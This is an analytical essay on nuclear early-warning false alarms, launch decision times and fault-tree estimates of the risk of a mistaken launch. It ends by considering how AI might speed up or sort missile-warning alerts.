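Barrett and colleagues describe a sequence in which a second sensor system has to back up the first before anyone calls a Threat Assessment Conference, but the conferences that Hart and Goldwater list don't follow it. In October 1979, a single radar misidentified a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile, and this alone led to a conference. In June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference after everyone had already decided that the data were false, to end the incident and make sure that all the posts knew there was no attack. A risk estimate based on the number of conferences therefore combines events of very different seriousness.

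### How the minutes are used

Marsh worked out when each step would occur if an enemy fired an intercontinental missile, or fired a missile from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore. The figures are minutes after launch, except in the last row.

| Event | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite reports a launch | 2 | 2 |
| Software labels it a threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
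| Radar confirms it | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD's commander gives his assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment for a launch order to work | 24 to 27 | 6 to 9 |
| Warhead lands | 30 | 12 |
| Minutes left for the president | 14 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

The latest time the president can order a launch depends on how long crews need to carry it out. Marsh starts with three minutes but thinks six is more realistic, because crews who received a real order would be shocked and might not believe it. If crews needed 15 minutes and radar confirmation came late, the president would have only 5 minutes to decide how to respond to an intercontinental missile. The conferences also take time, although officers can hold them while they wait for radar confirmation.

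If the missile comes from a submarine, radar may confirm the launch after 9.5 minutes, which is too late to order a response that would leave before impact. A submarine could also fire from closer in, or send its missile on a low path that radar picks up later. In either case, the president would have no time to order that response after confirmation.

These deadlines apply only to a president who wants to launch before the warheads land, not to one who relies on submarines to retaliate.

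### What counts as enough evidence

In Marsh's account, before a launch under attack, satellites and radar must agree, and the predicted impact point must be in friendly territory. The commander then reports high confidence. For a mistaken launch, satellites and radar would both have to give false alarms at the same time. Those false alarms would have to roughly agree on where the missiles came from and where they were going, and last long enough for crews to carry out the order.

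Launch on warning requires much less evidence than launch under attack. The president can act on a low-confidence assessment once the site of a single sensor confirms that sensor's report. Marsh wrote that the United States had a launch-under-attack policy in 1985 and had not adopted launch on warning. Under either policy, the president could still decide not to fire.

Launch on warning is attractive because it gives a leader more time to decide. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett and colleagues' paper gives estimates from an earlier model. The best guess is that an American president facing an intercontinental missile would have about 15 minutes under launch under attack and about 20 under launch on warning. For a submarine-launched missile, the time would increase from effectively nothing to about 3 minutes. A Russian leader would gain about 5 minutes against an intercontinental missile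 but nothing against a submarine-launched one, so acting on weaker evidence would not give Russia more time against the fastest kind of attack.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became an analyst of command systems, reported a different rule for high confidence. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, he wrote that NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough. Strategic intelligence here means the current estimate of how likely an attack is. In calm times that estimate is low, so both satellites and radar must report an attack. In a crisis the estimate may already be high, and a false alarm from either satellites or radar would then be enough for high confidence.

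But intelligence of this kind can't replace a second sensor. A report that the enemy is hostile and on alert only makes an attack more plausible, while radar can show that a missile is in the air. Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence estimate to a Bayesian prior, the probability assigned before new evidence arrives. Someone reasoning this way would start from a higher probability in a crisis but would still ask how often the sensor gives false alarms, which counting two sources out of three doesn't take into account.

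Blair also reported that, in a crisis, NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs or jamming might have caused it. If both rules applied, international tension and one broken sensor could in principle produce a high-confidence warning when no sensor had reported a missile. This is a weaker standard than any in Marsh's account, which assumes peacetime and requires two families of sensors. Blair's phrase "in effect" also suggests that he was describing how the procedure worked in practice, which may differ from the written rule.

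### The Soviet and Russian sequence

Podvig has reconstructed the Soviet procedure from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, since hardly any documents are available. The procedure also began with satellites and radars, but leaders were not normally asked to order a launch on that evidence alone. The warning system graded each alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The alarm then passed through the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff's command centre. Some alarms apparently reached the centre automatically.

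If the alarm seemed valid, the General Staff's duty officer would set up a conference call on a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to act, they would send a preliminary command. In peacetime the launch systems are physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command enables them to do so, but it doesn't launch anything.

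The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could give a launch order only after that, and they could still choose not to. Podvig thinks they might not have responded to a single missile, or even a single explosion, because they would have presumed it was an accident.

Soviet planners had practical reasons for waiting. They had no warning radars far beyond their borders, so they would have detected missiles late, with very little time to react. They also expected enough of their missiles to survive a first strike that they could still retaliate.

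The American sequence leads to a single decision, which the Soviet sequence split in two. Soviet leaders could respond to a warning without starting a war, and the final check did not depend on the sensors that had raised the alarm. It looked for nuclear explosions, which a training tape or a trick of the light cannot produce. The check could still fail if a terrorist nuclear bomb went off, and Barrett and colleagues include nuclear terrorism among the events that leaders might mistake for an attack by the other country.

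What Russia would do now is less clear. Its 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies, and a 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have written this partly to keep an attacker uncertain. He infers that the basic procedure has stayed the same, because the reasons for it have not changed.

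A crisis might loosen the Russian standard too. Barrett and colleagues quote a book edited by Podvig, according to which the system could issue a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though perhaps with stricter criteria and longer tracking. Their model treats the Russian steps as functionally equivalent to the American ones, which makes it easier to build but leaves out the wait for explosions.

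### Three American false alarms

The first well-known American case came in October 1960. By the standard account, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computer classified them as missiles. No warning satellites were in service to provide a second source. Officers at NORAD doubted the alarm partly because they knew from the news, which carried information no sensor could provide, that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

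On 9 November 1979, a training tape made NORAD's computers show a mass attack. Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, written soon afterwards, reports that ten interceptor aircraft took off and the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that bomber crews boarded their planes and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

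About six minutes later, satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles. A six-minute wait leaves the president time to decide if the supposed missiles are coming from Russia, but on Marsh's timings it would have used up all of the president's time if they had been coming from a nearby submarine. NORAD later built a separate test centre so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system. It cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

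The alarm of 3 June 1980 began in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty circuit, which GAO officials later said cost 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At 2:26 in the morning, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff at SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller at SAC still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

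Hart and Goldwater report that all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were seeing different attacks. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was following the routine for a Threat Assessment Conference. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft again.

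NORAD's staff had been unable to see what their equipment was sending, so they added a display of outgoing messages. They also changed the format of the test messages and installed software to check each outgoing message against the original data. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, because starting a bomber's engines is many steps short of sending it to attack. But Phillips pointed out that mistaken preparations could provoke a real Soviet attack. Hart and Goldwater worried instead about whether the controllers could have recognised a real attack if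 false data had come first.

The defence secretary told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In June 1980, those safeguards were mostly people comparing what different screens showed.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet software reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States. Within minutes it reported several more and issued a "missile attack" warning. The officer on duty at the satellite command centre, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But they could not see any launches in the satellites' images, and Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm.

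He also doubted the warning because he thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more than a few missiles. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier, and he knew that it gave false alarms. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff automatically, as earlier false alarms had, and he finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to accept it as real. Even if they had accepted it, the most serious step open to them would have been the preliminary command. His evidence is limited because the archives are closed and he has to rely mostly on memoirs and interviews. Still, the military took the alarm seriously enough to set up a high-level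 investigation.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway towards the North Pole, and a Russian warning radar detected it. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was much larger than any launched from the site before.

President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects leaders to the command system, to talk to his military chiefs. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat the event as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference. Podvig doubts that the alarm went that far. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the alarm. If Podvig is right, the alarm reached a command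 centre in Moscow, but Yeltsin never had to make a decision about it.

Soviet officers expected any nuclear war to follow a long crisis, and many distrusted their own warning equipment. Podvig thinks both helped them dismiss false alarms. That protection would be weaker in a crisis, when an attack seemed plausible, or if officers had learned to trust the warning system.

### What an automated assessor would have known

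Here, an automated assessor is any program, trained or rule-based, that judges whether an attack is under way. The last column shows whether such a program would have had the information that revealed that each alarm was false.

| Alarm | Step that failed | Step that caught it | Information used | Available to an automated assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland radar, 1960 | Software took moon echoes for missiles | Assessment at NORAD | Khrushchev was in New York, among other things | Only if someone had entered it |
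| Training tape, 1979 | Test data entered the live computers | Check against the sensors | Satellites showed no missiles | Yes, with a direct line to the satellites |
| Faulty circuit, 1980 | Equipment corrupted NORAD's messages | Comparison between command posts | No detections; illogical numbers; different displays | Yes, with the sensor data and the displays from several posts |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Software misread the light | Duty officer's assessment | No launches in the images; too few missiles; attack unlikely; new system | Images and numbers, yes; the rest only if someone had supplied it |
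| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Norway's notice did not reach the operators | Not established | Probably the rocket's path, which led away from Russia | The path, yes; the notice, no |

The 1980 alarm looks the easiest for a machine to recognize as false. Ordinary software can compare two sets of numbers that ought to match, and NORAD's repairs included such software. In 1960 and 1983, the sensors had picked up something real, and part of the case against each alarm came from knowledge of politics and of how an enemy would fight. A programmer could write a rule that treats any small attack as a false alarm. That rule would have given the right answer in 1983, but it would also dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at the capital.

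### Would an AI system have believed the 1979 tape?

Lin's claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have believed the tape, depends on where the false data entered. GAO traces the false data to the NORAD computers that processed and displayed warnings, not to the satellites or radars. Marsh writes that the sensor sites had no indication of a launch in the false alarms of 1978 to 1980. That can't be true of every alarm in those years, because a radar reported the falling rocket body in October 1979. But his statement agrees with the account that satellite data failed to confirm an attack during the November alarm. The people who exposed the tape therefore did use sensor data, which reached them by a route the tape had not affected.

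Lin is right about an AI system that received only the data in the contaminated computers. Those data showed a mass attack and nothing to contradict it, and a human officer looking only at that display would have seen the same thing. An AI system with its own connection to the sensors would also have received the live signals, which showed no attack, and could have reported the conflict. Lin's "almost certainly" is therefore too strong for a system that combines all the sensor data.

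His argument is stronger when the false data enter at the sensor site. Podvig recounts that in January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar unit in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked, without telling his superiors. The computer simulated an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. An AI system that combined reports from radar sites would have received this one from a genuine site on the normal line. To recognise the alarm as false, it would have needed data from another sensor covering the same area or information about the demonstration.

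Designers would also have to decide what the AI system should do when its sources conflict. If a satellite detects nothing during an apparent attack, there may be no missiles, or the satellite may have failed. Under the crisis rule that Blair reported, NORAD could count a failed sensor as evidence of attack. In 1979, an AI system that applied this rule and mistook the lack of satellite detections for a sensor failure would have counted the best evidence that the alarm was false as evidence of an attack.

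## How is the chance of a mistaken launch calculated from the steps?

According to the standard account, engineers at Bell Laboratories drew the first fault trees in the early 1960s to analyze the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. They wanted to know which combinations of faults could launch a missile without an order. The nuclear power industry later adopted the method. In both fields, engineers could test a switch or a valve many times, count its failures, and combine the failure rates of the parts into a failure rate for the whole system.

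Calculating the chance of failure is harder for a missile warning, because people carry out several of the steps. NORAD has counted its false alarms, but no leader has ever ordered a launch because of one, so the last step has no measured failure rate. Anyone who calculates the risk has to guess that rate or leave the step out.

### Marsh's two waiting times

Some early models gave people almost no role. Marsh describes one by Bernard Bereanu, which treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as four linked machines, so that an alarm in one automatically set off the others. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey assumed that war follows whenever a false alarm takes too long to recognise as false. Marsh objected that such models left out NORAD's decision process, which gave people many chances to stop the process before a launch.

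Her own calculation starts from NORAD's records, which show six Threat Assessment Conferences between 1977 and 1983. She treats each one as a false alarm and takes the rate to be one a year. (She divides by six years although her data cover seven, which makes little difference.)

Under launch on warning, one false alarm is enough to cause a mistaken launch. Marsh therefore estimates an expected wait of one year or more before an accidental war. It could be much longer, because the alarm would have to last long enough to persuade a president to act on a single family of sensors.

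A mistaken launch under attack requires two overlapping false alarms, one from satellites and one from radar. If a land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and crews need three minutes to fire, the second alarm has to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance that the next one arrives within 27 minutes is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. From this, Marsh calculates an expected wait of at least 19,467 years for such an overlap. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the wait is about 58,400 years.

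A second sensor thus seems to make the system almost 20,000 times safer, but only if the two alarms are independent. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from a training tape and a faulty circuit, not from the sensors. One tape can imitate satellite and radar detections together, so a false alarm from both does not require a coincidence expected once in 19,467 years. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. Marsh's figure is a fair estimate of how rarely two unrelated sensor faults would coincide, but it is a poor guide to how often the whole system would be wrong.

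### How the 2013 model combines the steps

Barrett and colleagues put an inadvertent launch by the United States or Russia at the top of their fault tree. Two kinds of gate connect the causes below it. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only if all of them occur.

The first gate is an OR because a mistaken launch could happen in a crisis or in a calm period. For one to happen in a calm period, a false alarm has to be serious enough for a Threat Assessment Conference, officers have to promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and the leader has to order a launch.

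The crisis branch has the same last two steps, but more kinds of alarm can start it. An alarm that reached only a Missile Display Conference also counts if it is still unresolved when decision time runs out. Barrett and colleagues took this idea from a later version of Sennott and Crissey's original. They applied it only to crises because, by Blair's account, a single sensor could be enough in a crisis under NORAD's rules. In either branch, a nuclear terrorist attack can also start the sequence.

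To attach numbers, the model treats false alarms as a Poisson process. In such a process events arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and a recent alarm makes the next one neither more nor less likely. If the average is x events a year, the chance of at least one event in t years is

1 − exp(−xt)

where exp(−xt) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −xt. For rare events the yearly chance is nearly equal to the rate. At a rate of 0.01 a year, the chance is just under 1 per cent in one year and about 63 per cent in a century.

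The gates then turn into simple arithmetic. At an OR gate the rates add up. At an AND gate, the rate of alarms is multiplied by the probability of each further failure, given that the earlier ones have happened. For the whole tree:

total rate = sum, over all types of alarm, of (rate of that alarm × probability of each further failure)

Two of those probabilities need formulas of their own. The first is the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out. If operators take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance is

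exp(−w/y)

If alarms take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve, 37 per cent are still open at the deadline when the decision time is 3.5 minutes, and about 0.3 per cent when it is 20 minutes. The formula assumes that an alarm which has lasted ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. That may well be wrong, since the alarms that last longest are presumably the most confusing, and Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption to check against data.

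The second formula estimates the chance of a failure that has never happened. Suppose there have been n opportunities and no failures. Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the n successes. The result is a spread of possible values for the probability p, with density

(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The average of this spread is 1/(n + 2), which is one half with no opportunities, a third after one success and 1 per cent after 98 successes. The formula never gives zero, which is sensible for a disaster that nobody has seen yet, but when n is small the result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption.

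### The numbers that go in

Barrett and colleagues give most of the inputs a range rather than a single number. Their software draws a value from each range, calculates the yearly risk, and repeats this 10,000 times, which produces a spread of estimates.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conferences a year | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255, equally likely | NORAD's counts for 1977–83 |
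| Threat Assessment Conferences a year | None (4 chances in 7) or two (3 in 7) | The same counts |
| Chance that a crisis begins in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Crises since the 1950s |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Average time to resolve a display conference | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Share of alarms that look like land-based missiles | Anything from 0 to 100% | No data |
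| Chance of a launch order after a Missile Attack Conference, calm period | One third on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket |
| The same, in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, one half on average | No cases |

The estimates of how often crises happen and how long they last are based on very few cases. The lower estimate, a 2 per cent chance of a crisis each year, counts only the Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years. The upper estimate, 6 per cent, counts three crises. The length of the Cuban crisis depends on what is thought to have made it dangerous. It lasted 13 days if measured from when American leaders learned of the missiles until the settlement, but 30 days if measured by how long American forces stayed on raised alert.

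The conference counts are more solid, but they are an awkward measure of danger because they depend partly on the rules for calling a conference. They rose sixfold, from 43 to 255, and Marsh gives three reasons other than a worse warning system: more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria for when to hold a conference.

### One branch by hand

In the following branch, the United States is in a crisis, and a sensor seems to show a missile from a Russian submarine. The calculation uses middle values from the ranges.

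If a crisis has a 2 per cent chance of beginning each year and lasts three weeks, the country is in crisis for an average of 0.02 × 21/365 = 0.00115 of the time, or about 0.1 per cent. The seven conference counts average 143 a year.

| Step | Factor | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences | 143 | 143 |
| Held during a crisis | 0.00115 | 0.16 |
| Apparent cause is a submarine missile | 0.5 | 0.082 |
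| Unresolved after 3.25 minutes, with an average of 3.5 | exp(−3.25/3.5) = 0.395 | 0.032 |
| Promoted to a Missile Attack Conference | 1/65 | 0.0005 |
| President orders a launch | 0.5 | 0.00025 |

The result is about one mistaken launch in 4,000 years from this branch alone. The 1/65 is illustrative and comes from applying the formula for failures that have never happened to the 63 serious alarms in the two countries since 1975, none of which was promoted.

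If the alarm instead seems to show a land-based missile, the president has about 20 minutes under launch on warning. Only 0.3 per cent of alarms then stay unresolved, which makes this branch about 130 times less dangerous. Decision time largely determines the result in this part of the model because it is in an exponent. Anything that let operators resolve alarms faster, including AI, would act through the same exponent.

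In the Russian version of this branch, Barrett and colleagues give a leader between zero and one minute to decide how to respond to a submarine missile, with zero the most likely value. Nearly every alarm therefore counts as unresolved, and the risk is more than twice the American figure. Very short decision times do put pressure on leaders, but this part of the model is hard to accept. The formula makes a launch before impact most likely at zero minutes, when it would be impossible because the leader would have no time to confer or get an order to the crews.

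### What came out

Barrett and colleagues ran the model under two assumptions about calm periods. In the base case, "Danger Calm", a leader might believe a false alarm and launch at any time. In "Safe Calm", leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis. The preprint and the Russian edition of the journal article, both by the same three authors, give the same results. All figures are chances per year.

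| | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% interval | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
| Median if one country keeps its submarines far away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Median if both do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Median if one country is on lower alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Median if both are | 0.005 | 0.001 |

A mean of 0.02 a year is one mistaken launch in 50 years, and a median of 0.009 is about one in 110. The mean is higher because a few of the 10,000 runs gave very high values. The most likely value is near the bottom of the range. The top of the interval is 350 times the bottom in the base case and 5,000 times in the other case. A government with a limit of, say, one in a thousand a year could not tell from these results whether it was meeting that limit.

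Based on mean values, about half of the base-case risk comes from crises, although the countries spend well under 1 per cent of the time in one. With these inputs, a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. The other half of the risk comes from calm periods. Barrett and colleagues conclude that if leaders might believe an alarm in calm periods, measures that work only in a crisis leave that half in place.

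Terrorism adds little to the chance of a mistaken launch. In the base case, ordinary false alarms lead to a Missile Attack Conference at a median rate of 0.01 a year, compared with 0.0006 for nuclear terrorist attacks. Leaders in the model order a launch after only a third to a half of such conferences on average, so it is strange that the median launch rate, 0.009 a year, is so close to the rate of conferences from false alarms. Rounding could explain some of this, but probably not all.

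Keeping submarines away from the other country's coast, an idea from an earlier RAND study, reduces the chance of a mistaken launch more than keeping forces on lower alert part of the time. The model assumes that the submarines stay far enough away that their missiles take as long to arrive as land-based ones, and that the other side believes the submarines have really gone. A country that moves its submarines gives its opponent's leader more time, so the move helps even if only one country makes it. The number of alarms stays the same, but operators resolve more of them before the deadline. Barrett and colleagues warn that a country could exploit the arrangement by bringing its submarines back for a surprise attack.

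Podvig proposed part-time lower alert, in which a country would take its forces off alert and put them back on in secret, so that an enemy could never choose a moment when they were down. The calculated reduction in risk follows almost directly from the assumption that a false alarm during the lower alert could not lead to a launch. If one of two equally risky countries is unable to launch half of the time, the total risk falls by a quarter, and if both are, it falls by half. Podvig himself suggested that forces should be off alert most of the time. If one side learned to detect the other's status first, it might be tempted to strike while the other's forces were off alert.

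### Where the estimate is weak

The alarm data were already 30 years old when the model appeared. NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s, so newer false alarms may be missing from the public record only because nobody publishes them. Barrett and colleagues admit that the rates may have changed and that seven years is a small sample. They also point to more recent incidents, such as the 2007 bomber flight that carried six nuclear cruise missiles by mistake, and the 45 minutes in October 2010 when controllers lost contact with 50 American ICBMs. These incidents support the claim that nuclear operations still go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how many false missile warnings occur in a year.

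Barrett and colleagues reran the model with lower alarm rates, and the risk fell, but by less than the alarm rates did. This is because of how the formula estimates the chance of a failure that has never happened. Suppose a country has had two serious alarms a year for 37 years and none has reached the leader. That counts as 74 successes, and the formula gives an average chance of 1 in 76 that the next alarm will reach the leader. At two alarms a year, that is 2/76, or about 0.026 alarms reaching the leader each year. With only one alarm a year, there would be 37 successes and the chance would rise to 1 in 39, so the number reaching the leader each year would still be about 0.026.

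The alarm rate has almost cancelled out. The result is close to one divided by the number of years without such an event, which an analyst could have calculated without a fault tree. This is reasonable in that a country with fewer alarms has less evidence that its officers stop them. But it also means that better sensors barely lower the calculated risk. The model estimates the officers' skill only from their record, although analysts know a fair amount about how they check an alarm. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this effect and say that their method is better at giving a range than a single best estimate.

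Barrett and colleagues count the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as a Missile Attack Conference, which lowers the average chance of a launch at this step in calm periods from a half to a third. Yet for the step before, they use a formula that assumes no alarm has ever been promoted to that level. Counting the rocket there too would roughly double the chance of promotion. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin for a decision, the rocket should not count at all, and the average chance of a launch returns to a half. Oddly, this less alarming account of the event gives a higher estimate. With so few cases, a single one can change a main input by 50 per cent.

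Barrett and colleagues use no evidence to set the chance that a leader orders a launch in a crisis. They let it be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, with an average of 50. They say they left out most of the research on how people and organisations decide under pressure. Many readers will find 50 per cent far too high for a president who has an ambiguous alarm and submarines at sea that could retaliate later. The mean crisis risk is proportional to this average, so lowering the average to 5 per cent would divide the mean risk by ten.

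The model also assumes that false alarms, crises and how fast operators resolve alarms are independent of each other. In a real crisis, both sides move forces, test equipment and watch their screens more closely, which could produce more alarms. Operators might resolve them faster because they are alert, or more slowly because they are afraid to dismiss any of them. Barrett and colleagues mention a narrower case of dependence, in which terrorists wait for a crisis before they attack.

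The model also leaves out the Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before launching. If Podvig is right that Russia still follows it, the model's estimate of Russia's share of the calm-period risk is too high.

Barrett and colleagues reply to most of these objections by asking readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any particular value. They think that their figures for crises and terrorism are probably too high, and that giving equal weight to every value from 0 to 1 also tends to push estimates up. But the model leaves out many ways in which a warning system could fail, which pushes the total down. Their advice seems right for comparing measures, because longer decision times reduce the risk whether its true value is 0.0002 or 0.07.

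They also offer a statistical check. Thirty-seven years without an inadvertent nuclear war is enough to reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any model whose mean estimate is above 0.08 a year. Their model passes, but almost any model would, and they concede that 8 per cent is too high to be a useful test. The check is also not fully independent, because the estimate already uses the uneventful record since 1975.

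### Hellman's estimate and the later models

In 2008, the cryptographer Martin Hellman proposed applying the methods of reactor safety to nuclear deterrence. He estimated the chance that deterrence fails at about 1 per cent a year, but did not estimate how often false alarms occur or how likely a leader would be to launch in response to one. Barrett and colleagues note that his figure is close to their base-case median.

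The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks. Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from every cause, while the 2013 model's covers only mistaken launches, so if both were exactly right, almost all the risk of nuclear war would come from mistaken launches. The estimates also share an input, because the 2013 model takes its chance of a crisis from Hellman. When the model assumes that leaders would launch only in a crisis, its result is roughly proportional to that chance.

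*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's 2016 RAND report, contains three fault trees without probabilities. The first is a simpler version of the 2013 tree without the terrorist branch. The second, which does not require any warning system to fail, starts with a conventional war in a country near Russia. American forces have to join the fighting and cross a Russian threshold for nuclear use. They can do so inadvertently, if commanders do not realise that Russia sees a target as vital, or accidentally, if a unit hits an unintended target. Russia then has to launch smaller nuclear weapons, and that launch has to escalate into a strategic one.

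The third tree concerns Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, which would let an officer in a bunker order retaliation if Moscow's leaders were dead. Western analysts disagree about how far the Soviet Union deployed it. For a launch to happen in this tree, Russian leaders must believe there is a crisis and have switched the system on. Its sensors must then register a nuclear explosion at about the same time as the bunker loses its links to headquarters, and the officer must let the launch go ahead.

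A single event can both trigger the explosion sensors and cut communications, so the two checks are not always independent. In a scenario that Barrett describes, terrorists do this with one bomb near Moscow. An analyst who multiplied the yearly chance of an explosion by the chance of a communications failure would get a number that is far too small, just as Marsh would have with the training tape. Asteroids could also trigger the sensors. About eight a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and in October 1990 American satellites detected one over the Pacific that the Pentagon took months to identify. A blast like that would probably leave the bunker's links intact, so checking for a loss of communications would still help prevent a mistaken launch.

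The trees also affect one another. Russian leaders who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths would have less reason to launch on warning, so removing Perimeter might raise the risk in the false-alarm tree. The quality of a warning system also changes over time. According to Barrett, Russia had no working early-warning satellites from 2014 until November 2015. The 2013 model's assumption that satellites and radar confirm each other in calm periods could not have held during that time.

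A mistaken launch is only one way a nuclear war could begin. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to list every way, and described 14 connected scenarios in two groups. In the first group, a state intends to strike first, perhaps after a crisis or conventional war has escalated. In the second, a state strikes first but believes it is retaliating, because of a false alarm or because it mistakes a nuclear explosion with another cause for an attack. They collected 60 historical incidents and matched them to the scenarios.

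They also describe the decision to launch differently from the 2013 model. Each state has an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold that the inclination must cross. A severe crisis raises the inclination, while a strong norm against nuclear use raises the threshold. The threshold may be lower for a leader who has small nuclear weapons available. The chance of a launch order therefore depends on who is in office and on recent events, so it is hard to represent with one constant probability for all crises.

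The 2018 model gives no probability, although two of the three people who built it had produced the 2013 figures. Baum and colleagues wrote that an estimate would need considerable guesswork and was "likely to be quite mistaken". Sixty incidents would be a much larger sample than one Norwegian rocket, but they are hard to use in an estimate because historians disagree about how close each came to war. Baum and colleagues cite one study arguing that many incidents came close and another arguing that none since 1945 has. For example, in October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, its captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov helped to calm the captain down, and the submarine was never about to fire.

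## What could AI change in detecting and assessing an attack?

In the 2013 model, the danger from a false alarm depends heavily on how fast operators resolve it, and faster assessment is also the main benefit armed forces hope to get from AI. The clearest recent sign of this came in September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, published a call to companies titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The call is for software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. New data should appear within five seconds, and preferably two. Each alert must carry a confidence score. Depending on the setting, the alert could go to an analyst who decides what to do, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated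 process.

The call concerns missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear command. It is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted to buy, which may differ from what it has. Work on narrower tools began earlier. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks.

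AI could sort the alerts from each sensor, combine data from different sensors, work out what kind of attack is under way, and forecast an attack from intelligence before anyone launches.

### Sorting sensor alerts

Satellites and radars produce more signals than people can examine, so software raises an alert only when a signal passes a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the system misses fewer launches but raises more false alarms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a Cold War total of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, each of which somebody had to assess. Those were probably NORAD's display conferences, since NORAD's counts of them add up to 999 for 1977 to 1983.

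A trained model could ease this trade-off by using more features of the signal. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the hope that AI will reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, which moving a threshold can't do. Agahi adds that software could look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings and warn operators that the sensor is faulty.

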